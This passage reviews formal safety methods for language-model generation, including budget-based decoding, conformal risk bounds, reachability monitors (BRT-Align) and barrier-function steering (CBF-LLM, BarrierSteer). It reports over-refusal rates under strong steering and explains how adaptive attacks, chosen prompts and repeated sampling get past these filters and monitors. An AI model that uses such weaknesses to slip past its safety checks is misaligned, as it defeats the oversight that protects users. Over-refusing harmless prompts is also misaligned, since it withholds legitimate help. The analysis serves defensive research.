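| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

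Safe RLHF's average harm score on Alpaca-7B was far below the limit of zero, yet more than 9% of its responses were unsafe. RePO cut that to about 4%, though its constraint requires zero. GPT-4 rated 28% of RePO's responses unsafe, but on a different mix of prompts, so the gap doesn't come entirely from disagreement between the judges.

### A running budget

Castellano and colleagues' left-or-right problem showed that a policy must keep count of damage to respect a limit on every run. *InferenceGuard* does this during text generation, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, add the remaining safety budget z to the state, a technique from *Saute RL*. The budget starts at d and each token's cost reduces it:

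z ← (z − cost) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps the budget in the units of the current step. With γ = 1, a budget of 10 and costs of 2, 0 and 5, the remaining budget is 8, then 8, then 3. Costs can't be negative, because harmless text later in the response could then refill the budget.

The objective then assigns an infinite penalty to running out of budget, so any policy that does this with positive probability has an infinite expected penalty. The theorem therefore states that if an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty exists, it stays within budget almost surely. This holds separately for each starting prompt, so unlike HC-RLHF's guarantee, it doesn't depend on how often users send different prompts. The guarantee still relies on the cost model, since "safe" means that the total learned cost stays within the budget.

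The working algorithm only approximates this optimal policy. It samples several possible continuations from the language model, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. A small network called a *critic* uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the response will finish within budget and how good it will be. The algorithm heavily penalises any continuation that the critic gives less than a 50% chance of staying within budget.

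The critic can be wrong, and the search can choose only from the continuations it samples. On Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget of 10, so about one in eleven exceeded a limit that, by the theorem, the optimal policy would almost never exceed. On Beaver-v3, a model already trained for safety with Safe RLHF, the figure was 100%. These were still the best safety rates among the methods compared. Methods that used a Lagrange multiplier had reasonable average costs but did not keep every response within the budget. Another method, ARGS, avoided harm partly by giving very short answers.

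Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. If a prompt makes every sampled continuation harmful, the search cannot select a safe one, even if a simple refusal would have been within budget.

### What 300 clean tests show

A developer can also estimate an upper bound on how often a model responds harmfully without a theory of how the model works. Suppose people check responses to 300 independently drawn prompts and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of this result is (1−p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p = 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%.

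This limits the rate of harm directly and requires no access to the weights. But the number of tests needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter. An upper bound of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

*Conformal risk control* uses similar statistics to set a safety mechanism. Suppose a filter blocks responses whose harm score exceeds a threshold. The developer tries different thresholds on n calibration prompts and records a loss of 1 for each harmful response that gets through. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the rule: choose the least strict setting for which

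(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α. With α = 1%, the filter may let through two harmful responses on 300 calibration prompts. That seems more lenient than the 300 clean tests because this guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration prompts, so an unlucky set can produce a filter with a true error rate above 1%.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims by models that read images, instead requires the risk to be below its target with high probability. This stronger requirement loosens the limit that can be guaranteed. With 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 possible thresholds, testing each threshold at a 10% risk level guarantees only a 17% level for all of them together.

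The method needs no model of dynamics or of how text is generated. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) treats the language models it chooses between as black boxes, and *CORA* (2026) uses the method to limit the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate a phone. The method does need *exchangeability*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the calibration examples and the new one. This means the next prompt may differ from the calibration prompts only by chance.

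An adversarial user breaks this assumption by choosing the prompt. Suppose the model always gives a harmful answer to one kind of request, and such requests make up 0.5% of the test distribution. A set of 300 random tests has a 22% chance of including none of them. The developer then correctly reports that the overall rate of harm is below 1%, but a user who sends only those requests gets a harmful response every time. If the attacker invents a new kind of prompt, it may have had no chance of appearing in the tests.

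An attacker can get a harmful response without a special prompt by trying enough times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. An attacker can also use each reply to improve the next attempt, so the prompts are no longer exchangeable.

Developers can include known jailbreaks in their tests, but the bound then covers only attackers who draw from the same collection. In control-theoretic terms, an attacker's message is a disturbance with no known probability distribution, so only an "always" guarantee would cover it.

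## Backward reachability applied to text generation

*Reachability analysis* is one way to compute an "always" guarantee. It assumes the worst-case disturbance instead of assigning probabilities to disturbances, and works backwards from the failure set to find every state in which the controller can no longer avoid failure. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) applied it to language model safety with a method called BRT-Align. As far as they know, they were the first to do so.

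### The closest approach to failure

The designer first writes a *margin function* ℓ(s), which is negative when the state s is in the failure set. For the car heading for a wall, ℓ is the distance to the wall. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best to keep that margin large:

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) )

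For the car, V = x − v²/(2a), where x is the distance, v is the speed and a is the maximum braking deceleration. At 60 m and 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², V is 20 m, which is the distance the car has to spare. At 30 m and the same speed, V is −10 m.

The states with a negative value form the *backward reachable tube*. These are the states from which the controller cannot avoid failure within a given time or, if there is no time limit, all the states outside the maximal safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the tube from a backward reachable *set*, which contains only states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the period. The set would leave out states from which an aircraft enters forbidden airspace but leaves before the period ends.

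If there are disturbances, the opponent chooses them to make V as small as possible, just as the worst-case proof for the car assumed the weakest brakes in the range.

In discrete time, the value function satisfies a recursion, where s′ is the next state and u the input:

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over u of V(s′) )

After one second of full braking, the car has gone from 60 m to 42.5 m and slowed from 20 to 15 m/s, and the value is still 20 m. After one second of coasting, it is at 40 m and moving at 20 m/s, and the value is zero. Braking gives the larger value, so V = min(60, 20) = 20 m. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but this recursion keeps only the worst moment, so good behaviour later cannot offset a failure.

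A safety filter can therefore leave the system alone until V falls to zero, as Bansal and Tomlin (2020) point out in *DeepReach*.

### Grids and their limits

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. Its central term is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the worst disturbance. As the car approaches the wall, the shrinking distance lowers V by v metres per second, while full braking raises V at the same rate by reducing the stopping distance. V therefore stays constant under full braking and falls under weaker braking.

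Few systems have a formula for V as simple as the car's. The standard software covers the state space with a grid, sets V equal to ℓ at the end of the period, and works backwards in time. With 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10,000 values, a five-dimensional vehicle needs 10 billion, and a ten-dimensional one needs 10²⁰.

Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit for grid-based computation at about five dimensions. Attempts at seven used very coarse grids and quickly accumulated numerical errors. Engineers can sometimes split a larger system into small parts, and Bansal and colleagues report computing tubes for a ten-dimensional quadrotor this way. But the hidden state of Llama2-7b, one of the models that BRT-Align steers, has 4,096 dimensions. A grid with only two points per dimension would have about 10¹²³³ values.

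### What neural approximations gave up

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. The training procedure samples random states and penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, starting at the end of the period and gradually extending backwards. Bansal and Tomlin used it on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional one with a narrow passage. The designer still has to know the dynamics, and a small training error doesn't show that V has the right sign at every state. Three years later, *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) still reported no known method for accurately verifying a high-dimensional tube.

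Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, had taken a different route, which needs only samples of the system's behaviour. The obstacle was that the recursion for V can have many solutions. For a car parked 5 m from the wall, it reads V = min(5, V). The right answer, 5, satisfies this, but so do 0 and −100, and a learning algorithm that starts from a wrong answer may never leave it. They therefore added a discount factor γ:

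V(s) = (1−γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min( ℓ(s), max over u of V(s′) )

For the parked car, only 5 satisfies this version. In general, each update is now a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact solutions for simple systems and ran simulations with up to 18 dimensions.

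The discounted equation solves a slightly different problem. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the discounted solution approaches the original V as γ tends to 1. For any smaller γ, the solution is at or above the true value, so it can label a doomed state safe but never a safe state doomed. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for changing the meaning of reachability in this way, and proposes one that leaves the boundary of the tube unchanged.

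### How BRT-Align works

Somil Bansal, who worked on both the 2017 tutorial and DeepReach, is also one of the two people behind BRT-Align. The method has four parts:

1. **State.** A language model's full state includes stored activations for every token so far, so it grows as the model writes. BRT-Align uses only the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20, a vector of fixed length.
2. **Failure set.** A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets gives the probability that the text so far is offensive. The margin ℓ is 0.5 minus that probability, so text counts as a failure once the classifier thinks it at least as likely offensive as not.
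3. **Value function.** A small neural network learns to predict V from the hidden state. Its training data are responses that the language model wrote to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. One variant, RL-BRT-Align, uses the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99. A simpler one, Sample-BRT-Align, labels every hidden state in a response with the margin of the finished text.
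4. **Steering.** If the predicted value is above a threshold, the model continues undisturbed. Otherwise, the software samples random vectors up to a maximum length R, adds each to the hidden state, and keeps the one with the highest predicted value.

Karnik and Bansal tested RL-BRT-Align on five open models. On Llama2-7b, it flagged 98.5% of the completions that turned out offensive and passed 75.0% of the rest. Only 14% of Llama2-7b's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive, so at that rate about six in ten flags would be false alarms.

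They report that the monitor anticipates harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. In one example, the model was continuing a news story about a footballer in a restaurant, and the monitor raised the alarm before another character insulted him. However, the averages in their table are for the position of the first flagged token, which ranged from about the 7th for Falcon-7B to the 12th for gpt-oss-20b. The length of the warning also depends on how much later the offensive words appear.

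Steering was measured by counting how many responses became inoffensive on prompts that had previously led to offensive ones. Coherence was measured as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response. One baseline was RE-Control, an earlier method from *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Made safe, RL-BRT-Align | Made safe, RE-Control | Coherence, RL-BRT-Align | Coherence, RE-Control |
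|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 48% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 38% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 17% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On every model, RL-BRT-Align made more responses safe but reduced coherence somewhat. The coherence score mostly reflects whether a response stays on topic, so it can miss nonsense. In one steered response, Llama2-7b generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

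The same classifier labeled the training data and judged the results. It detects only offensive language, so garbled text passes as safe. Karnik and Bansal also chose the threshold and R using the BeaverTails test set, one of the three sets they reported results on, though they tuned RE-Control on it too.

Steering also seems to have made some harmless responses unsafe. Making 67% of the unsafe cases safe should have raised gpt-oss-20b's share of safe responses across all prompts from 98.1% to about 99.4%, but it rose only to 98.3%. False alarms probably triggered steering on harmless text, some of which then became offensive. However, the overall figures come from a single training run, while the 67% is an average over five.

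The perturbations can be very large. The rule selects the vector with the highest predicted value, not the shortest one that would be enough, although Karnik and Bansal call the perturbations minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B they set R to 100, while the longest layer-20 hidden state they measured for that model had a length of 80. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a vector drawn uniformly from it would usually be longer than the hidden state it modifies. The value network was trained on undisturbed text, so it has to extrapolate to predict what happens after such a large change.

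### From a tube to a forecast

Karnik and Bansal define the tube in the standard way, as the hidden states from which the model reaches a failure whatever the control input. They then drop the maximum over inputs and compute the smallest margin when nobody steers:

V(zₜ) = min over τ from t to T of ℓ(z_τ)

Here z is the hidden state and T is the end of the response. For a car whose driver never brakes, the same calculation gives a negative value at 60 m, although the car could stop with 20 m to spare. The calculation predicts only what this driver will do, so it leaves out the option of braking, which the original value function includes.

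They write that a harmful completion is inevitable once V is zero or less, but that is true only if nobody intervenes. The tube as defined contains only states from which no permitted perturbation can prevent a harmful completion, so every successful intervention started from a state outside it. For a monitor, dropping the maximum at least errs on the side of caution, because the states from which an unsteered model fails include all those from which it would fail even with steering.

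Similar methods in robotics kept the maximum. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes safety filters that also work on learned internal representations, but there a negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes networks that learn a value for each combination of state and action, so the filter can look up the safest action instead of searching at random. Pandya and colleagues also keep the maximum in their guardrail for agents and define failure by events in the world, such as a collision.

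BRT-Align also assumes *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so each prompt leads to exactly one response. With the usual random sampling, a single prompt can lead to both harmless and harmful responses. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines reachability as the total probability of all continuations up to a given length that a judge considers harmful.

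They estimated this probability by following only the most likely tokens at each step. Given 100 harmful requests, all four models they tested refused every time under greedy decoding. Yet the estimated probability of a harmful continuation ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. A monitor that checks only the greedy response could not tell these two models apart. This probability also describes an unsteered model, so it is a forecast rather than a backward reachable tube.

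The remaining differences come from learning V from samples. The layer-20 state of one token does not determine what comes next, because the model also uses its stored activations for earlier tokens. The network can therefore only estimate V, and no theorem bounds its error.

Discounting adds an error that makes a response look safer than it is. Suppose the margin is 0.45 throughout a response and drops to −0.05 at the last token. With γ = 0.99, even a perfectly trained network would give a negative value only within the last ten tokens before the failure. If the margin dropped to −0.45 instead, the warning could come 68 tokens ahead.

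BRT-Align thus predicts whether a classifier will flag the text that the unsteered model is about to write. Its error rates were measured on test prompts, so they do not cover prompts chosen by an attacker.

### RE-Control and the value of the minimum

RE-Control makes no claim to find a tube. Its value function is the expected final reward of the unsteered model, with tokens sampled in the usual way:

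V(s) = E[ V(s′) ], and at the end of the response V equals the reward model's score.

At each token, the software moves the last layer's hidden state in the direction that raises V fastest. Kong and colleagues keep the steps few and small so that the text stays close to what the model would have written. On a standard dataset for helpfulness and harmlessness, this steering raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 57.6% to 75.6%. The whole test took 0.85 hours, against 0.60 without steering. The closest competitor, which scores candidate tokens as the model writes, reached 74.6% in 32 hours.

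Like Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, an expected value lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, which a worst-case value would not.

However, this difference cannot explain BRT-Align's large lead over RE-Control. Greedy decoding produces only one response, so the expected final margin equals the final margin. Karnik and Bansal used the same margin as RE-Control's reward, so RE-Control and Sample-BRT-Align had the same ideal value function. Yet on Llama2-7b, Sample-BRT-Align caught 96% of offensive completions and RE-Control caught almost none. The gap must come from how the two networks were trained. Sample-BRT-Align learns directly from the finished text, while RE-Control learns each value from its own estimate for the next token.

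Comparing the two BRT-Align variants better tests the effect of using the minimum over time, though RL-BRT-Align also had extra training, since it started from Sample-BRT-Align's weights. RL-BRT-Align made 54% of Falcon-7B's unsafe cases safe, against 29% for Sample-BRT-Align. On the other four models, its advantage was between 0 and 6 percentage points. On Llama2-7b, it caught slightly more offensive completions, 98.5% against 96.0%, but correctly passed only 75.0% of the harmless ones, against 84.0%. Some of those false alarms may come from the scoring, which used only the finished text. Flagging a response that seemed offensive halfway through but not at the end would count as a false alarm, even though a tube should include that response.

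### Steering and reachability in 2026

*Pref-CTRL* (2026) trains RE-Control's value function on human preferences between pairs of responses. It consistently outperformed RE-Control and did about as well as DPO, but its results depend on carefully tuned step sizes, and the experiments covered only single-turn prompts.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, address the damage that large perturbations do to text. RE-Control limits the length of the vector it adds, but two vectors of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts. *Minimally Invasive Steering* instead penalises an approximation to the KL divergence from the unsteered model. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. Raising both by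 0.1 gives zero, because the probabilities stay the same.

Their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven tests, with diversity and coherence close to those of best-of-N. The approximation is accurate only for small perturbations, so it would be of little use for vectors as long as those BRT-Align used on Qwen2-1.5B. The method also optimises a reward and has no failure set.

Researchers have also applied reachability to agents that use software tools. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs of past tool calls to build a filter designed to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome below a chosen level during a task of limited length.

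## Barrier functions applied to text generation

Finding a backward reachable tube requires solving for the value function over the whole state space. A *barrier function* avoids that computation. The designer proposes a function h that is non-negative on some candidate safe set, then checks an inequality that limits how fast h can fall. If the inequality holds, the set is safe, though it may be smaller than the maximal safe set.

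### From checking a controller to correcting one

Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced *barrier certificates* in 2004 to verify systems whose controller is already fixed. With the signs used here, a certificate is a function h that is non-negative at every starting state, negative at every failure state, and cannot go from non-negative to negative while the system runs. For the car at distance x and speed v, let h be the earlier value function, x − v²/(2a), with a = 5 m/s². It certifies that a driver who always brakes fully never crashes, because h then stays constant, but it does not certify that a driver who never brakes is safe.

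A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a tool for choosing the input. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, take their definition from a 2016 paper by Ames, Tabuada and others. In its simplest form, h is a CBF if at every state in the safe set some input satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number. The function may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. It follows that h is always at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which is never negative.

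If the driver brakes at u m/s², the car's h changes at the rate −v(1 − u/a), and the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 20. With α = 0.5, the car must brake at no less than 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s². At the same speed, the minimum rises to 3.75 m/s² when h is 10 and to the full 5 m/s² when h is 0. A larger α lets the car brake later. With α = 1, the car may still coast at 60 m.

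A safety filter applies this condition by solving a small optimisation problem at every moment:

minimise (u − u_driver)² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve many times a second. If the driver coasts at 60 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

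The method works only with a suitable choice of h. The plain distance x is unsuitable because it changes at the rate −v, which braking cannot change instantly. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the condition would be −20 ≥ −15, which no input could make true. Engineers solve this with a *second-order* CBF. They define h₁ = ḣ + αh, which here is αx − v, and limit how fast h₁ falls, because braking directly affects that rate. However, the constraint may require more braking than the car can deliver. At 40 m and 20 m/s, h₁ is zero and the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice its maximum.

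### Filtering the next token

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) puts a barrier filter between a language model and the step that samples the next token. A classifier estimates the probabilities that the text so far is negative, neutral or positive, and h is the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. A text scored 0.85 positive, 0.10 neutral and 0.05 negative has h = 0.75.

Text moves in steps, so the condition compares two successive values:

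h(text with new token) ≥ (1−α) · h(text so far)

When h = 0.75, a filter with α = 0.3 allows only tokens that leave h at 0.525 or more. The minimum falls to 0.15 with α = 0.8 and to zero with α = 1. At α = 1, the filter becomes what Miyaoka and Inoue call a blacklist, which rejects a token only if the text would stop being positive. In each case, the filter sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and scales up the rest.

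Miyaoka and Inoue prove in a later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), that this rescaling is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that leaves only allowed tokens. It therefore serves the same purpose as the quadratic program. If the allowed tokens initially had 90% of the probability, the KL divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats.

Applying barrier functions to text generation keeps most of the original mathematics. The dynamics are known exactly, so the filter can try each token and score the result. If the text starts with h ≥ 0 and some token is allowed at every step, h never becomes negative, whichever tokens are sampled. Neither Safe RLHF nor the KL penalty could offer such an "always" guarantee.

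However, the construction does not ensure that an allowed token exists. A sentiment score describes the text so far, much as x describes the car's distance but not its stopping distance. A sentence can score well and still have no continuation that is both positive and sensible. Unlike a car's motion, text can be undone, because software can delete tokens that no user has seen yet. *RBCBF*, a method presented at ICML in 2026, combines barrier control with this kind of rollback. It treats a violation at the end of a response as risk that built up along the way, and uses that buildup to choose where to intervene.

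The guarantee also covers only what the classifier measures. In the 2024 experiment, Llama 3 8B continued the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" 100 times under each filter, adding up to 30 tokens each time. Miyaoka and Inoue report that every filtered text was positive, yet one of their examples from the blacklist filter ends "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." The 2025 paper acknowledges that the classifier, which was trained on complete texts, may misjudge fragments such as "It is a".

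The filters rejected different numbers of tokens per text, on average.

| Filter | Rejected tokens |
|---|---|
| Blacklist (α = 1) | 210 |
| CBF, α = 0.8 | 138 |
| CBF, α = 0.3 | 162 |

As long as h is positive, both CBF filters apply a stricter test at each step than the blacklist does, yet they rejected fewer tokens, probably because they keep the text well inside the positive region, where fewer continuations would cross the boundary. Miyaoka and Inoue interpret the result as less intervention. However, a count of rejected tokens is a crude measure of intervention, because it gives a token the model would almost never have chosen the same weight as its most probable token. The KL divergence from their later theorem would be a better measure, but the 2024 paper does not report it.

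Filtering also takes a lot of computation. For each new token, the algorithm checks candidates in the order the model ranks them until it finds 30 that are allowed, so a 30-token text needs more than 900 calls to the classifier.

The 2025 version adds a variant that looks several tokens ahead. A filter that checks every token would block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at the third or fourth word. The variant has the model write several candidate blocks of tokens, keeps those whose last token satisfies the condition, and picks one of them according to its probability. The text can leave the safe set mid-block, so the guarantee holds only at the end of each block. The theorem about the smallest change no longer applies either. The variant also favors likely blocks twice, when the model writes the candidates and when the software chooses among them.

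### A polytope around safe hidden states

Scoring hidden states takes much less computation than running a second language model on every candidate token. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) score hidden states using SaP (Safety Polytope). A *polytope* is a region bounded by flat faces, and each face represents one learned constraint.

SaP comes from constrained decision processes. If a cost is a weighted sum of features of behaviour, a policy's expected cost is the same weighted sum of its average features. Any mixture of safe policies is therefore safe, and their average features enclose a convex region that a learner can find from examples of safe behaviour alone. Chen and colleagues take this result from earlier work on learning constraints from demonstrations, but they draw a polytope around the features of single texts rather than the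 average features of policies. They offer the result as motivation for this step, and it does not show that a text inside the learned polytope is safe.

The method first passes the hidden state through a small layer that separates different safety concepts. Training then places the faces of the safe region so that safe examples lie inside all of them and each unsafe example lies outside at least one. If a hidden state falls outside the region during generation, the software approximates the nearest point inside, using a few steps of a Lagrange multiplier method, and continues from there.

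The polytope classified 91% of test examples correctly for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural classifier with the same number of parameters did better, with 97%, 93% and 88% respectively. But the polytope provides an explicit safe set whose faces people can inspect. Chen and colleagues found that individual faces came to specialise in different kinds of harm.

SaP has no condition on the rate of change, so it has no equivalent of the car's gradual braking. It changes the hidden state only once the state is outside the polytope, and then moves it back in.

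### BarrierSteer and its assumed dynamics

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat faces with curved boundaries and the search with a formula from barrier theory. Wei Xiao co-wrote both *BarrierSteer* and the earlier paper on high-order CBFs from which Silvestre and colleagues adapt their second-order definition.

The training data are layer-20 hidden states from responses labelled safe or unsafe. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Sure". Five-layer networks then learn functions that are non-negative on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones. These functions partly predict whether the finished response will be safe, as in Sample-BRT-Align, which also gave every hidden state the label of the finished text.

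The software next solves a quadratic program for each token. With z for the hidden state and h for a learned barrier, it is

minimise ‖u − (z_t − z_{t−1})‖² subject to ∇h(z_t)·u + αh(z_t) ≥ 0

where ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. The steered state is z_{t−1} + u. The objective keeps it close to where the model was going, and the constraint is the CBF condition for a system whose dynamics are ż = u. (The paper writes ḣ = u, because it uses h for the hidden state.)

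For the car, the input is the brake, and physics determines how braking changes distance and speed. Under ż = u, the controller sets the motion of the state directly, as if the driver could lift the car and put it down anywhere. The constraint therefore omits the language model's dynamics, which enter only through the objective, as a preference for small changes.

With such dynamics, every smooth function is a control barrier function on its own safe set, even one unrelated to harm. At any state where h ≥ 0, the input u = 0 satisfies the CBF condition, because a state that doesn't change stays safe. The condition therefore can't rule out any smooth h, whereas for the car it ruled out x and allowed x − v²/(2a).

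After the software changes the layer-20 state in a real language model, the remaining layers turn that state into a token. The token enters at the first layer and produces a new layer-20 state. The constraint does not limit where this new state falls, so the software can only check it and correct it again.

The theorem by Tran and colleagues states that a steered state satisfies the control barrier function condition for the combined barrier, and that the safe set is *locally* forward invariant under the local dynamics. They do not assume that these dynamics describe a whole response. They also say that the guarantee depends on the barriers having learned the intended notion of safety, and that it applies to hidden states and gives no strict worst-case guarantee for text. The abstract of *BarrierSteer* on the ICLR conference website says that safety mechanisms need "rigorous theoretical guarantees"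 but does not mention these conditions.

If a state is already outside the safe set, the theorem guarantees that the violation shrinks exponentially. At the default setting of α = 0.01, the violation must shrink by about 1% per token. At that rate, it would take about 69 tokens to halve and would approach zero without ever reaching it.

For the car and for CBF-LLM, a larger α makes the filter more lenient because it lets h fall faster, but in BarrierSteer it makes the steering stronger. The effect reverses because h is negative in the cases that matter, so αh sets how quickly the state must recover. BarrierSteer mainly pulls responses back into the safe set and does much less to stop them from leaving it.

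### How well BarrierSteer works

The main test measured how often attacks got harmful responses to HarmBench requests. The first two columns show the average over nine fixed kinds of attack, and the others show results for an adaptive attack, which optimises against the defended model.

| Model | Fixed, undefended | Fixed, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
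|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 24.8% |

The barriers blocked almost all fixed attacks. But they had been trained on the same nine kinds of attack, with 320 harmful requests used for training and 80 others for testing. The result shows that the barriers work on new requests when the kind of attack was included in training.

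Tran and colleagues used the adaptive attack only for testing, and its success against BarrierSteer varied widely. On Gemma-2-9B, where no fixed attack succeeded, the adaptive attack worked 53% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs. On Llama2-7B, it worked only 1.6% of the time. With a safety reminder in the prompt instead of BarrierSteer, the attack worked 2% of the time on Llama2-7B, but the model refused 68% of harmless test prompts, compared with 43% with BarrierSteer.

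Steering strength can be changed while the model is in use. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts the model refuses, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of math problems.

| α | Adaptive attack succeeds | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
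| 0.01 (default) | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The strongest setting nearly defeats the adaptive attack, but largely by keeping the model from answering. At this setting, the model refuses three-quarters of harmless prompts and loses more than half of its advantage over random guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

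At the default setting, GSM8K scores fell by less than two percentage points or not at all on three of the four models. On Qwen2-1.5B, the score halved, even at a tenth of the default strength. SaP and two methods that steer in a fixed direction caused nearly the same drop on this model, so the cause may be something these methods share rather than the size of the correction.

Two further experiments help show which parts of BarrierSteer matter. The first trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and combined them with a formula that closely approximates the smallest of the 14 values. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 22.8% of test prompts without steering, an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14. With 14 linear barriers instead of neural ones, the rate was 2.9%, so curved boundaries help, but linear ones achieve most of the reduction. The second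 experiment used the same learned barriers to determine when to intervene, but steered the model in a fixed direction. This blocked far fewer attacks than BarrierSteer, so detection alone does not account for the method's advantage.

The formula was also faster than SaP, taking 2.4 milliseconds to steer a token, compared with 191 for SaP with 100 optimisation steps and 140 with one.

These measurements are evidence that BarrierSteer is a practical defence against familiar attacks. The theorem explains little of this performance, because it would hold equally well if the barrier had learned the wrong safe set.

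### Layers as time

Silvestre and colleagues do include the model's dynamics. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors a little, so a differential equation can approximate the whole stack, with depth treated as time. The system runs once for each pass through the layers, which yields one new token.

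They propose placing one extra token in front of the prompt and letting a controller move its vector freely during the pass. *Attention*, the mechanism by which tokens draw information from each other, carries the effect to the last token, from which the model predicts what comes next. The barrier is

h = γ − toxicity

where γ is a threshold and a classifier computes the toxicity from the last token's vector.

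The controller moves the first token, but h depends on the last one. The input therefore does not appear in ḣ, just as braking does not immediately change the car's distance, so the proof needs a second-order CBF. The input must be able to change h₁, which requires that the classifier's score respond to small movements of the last token, at least outside the interior of the safe set, and that the matrix describing how the first token influences the last token's motion be invertible.

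A matrix is invertible unless its determinant is zero. Here the determinant is an analytic function of the attention weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. Silvestre and colleagues rule out the first case with an example in which every token attends equally to all others. They conclude that a toxicity classifier with this mild property is a second-order CBF for almost every choice of weights.

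The theorem shows only that a suitable input exists. The paper leaves the design of the controller to others and contains no experiments. Invertibility also does not guarantee that the input has much influence. In the example from the proof, with 32 attention heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, moving the first token changes the last token's rate of motion by only 1/2,000 as much. The theorem allows enormous inputs, and a controller may need them to have any effect.

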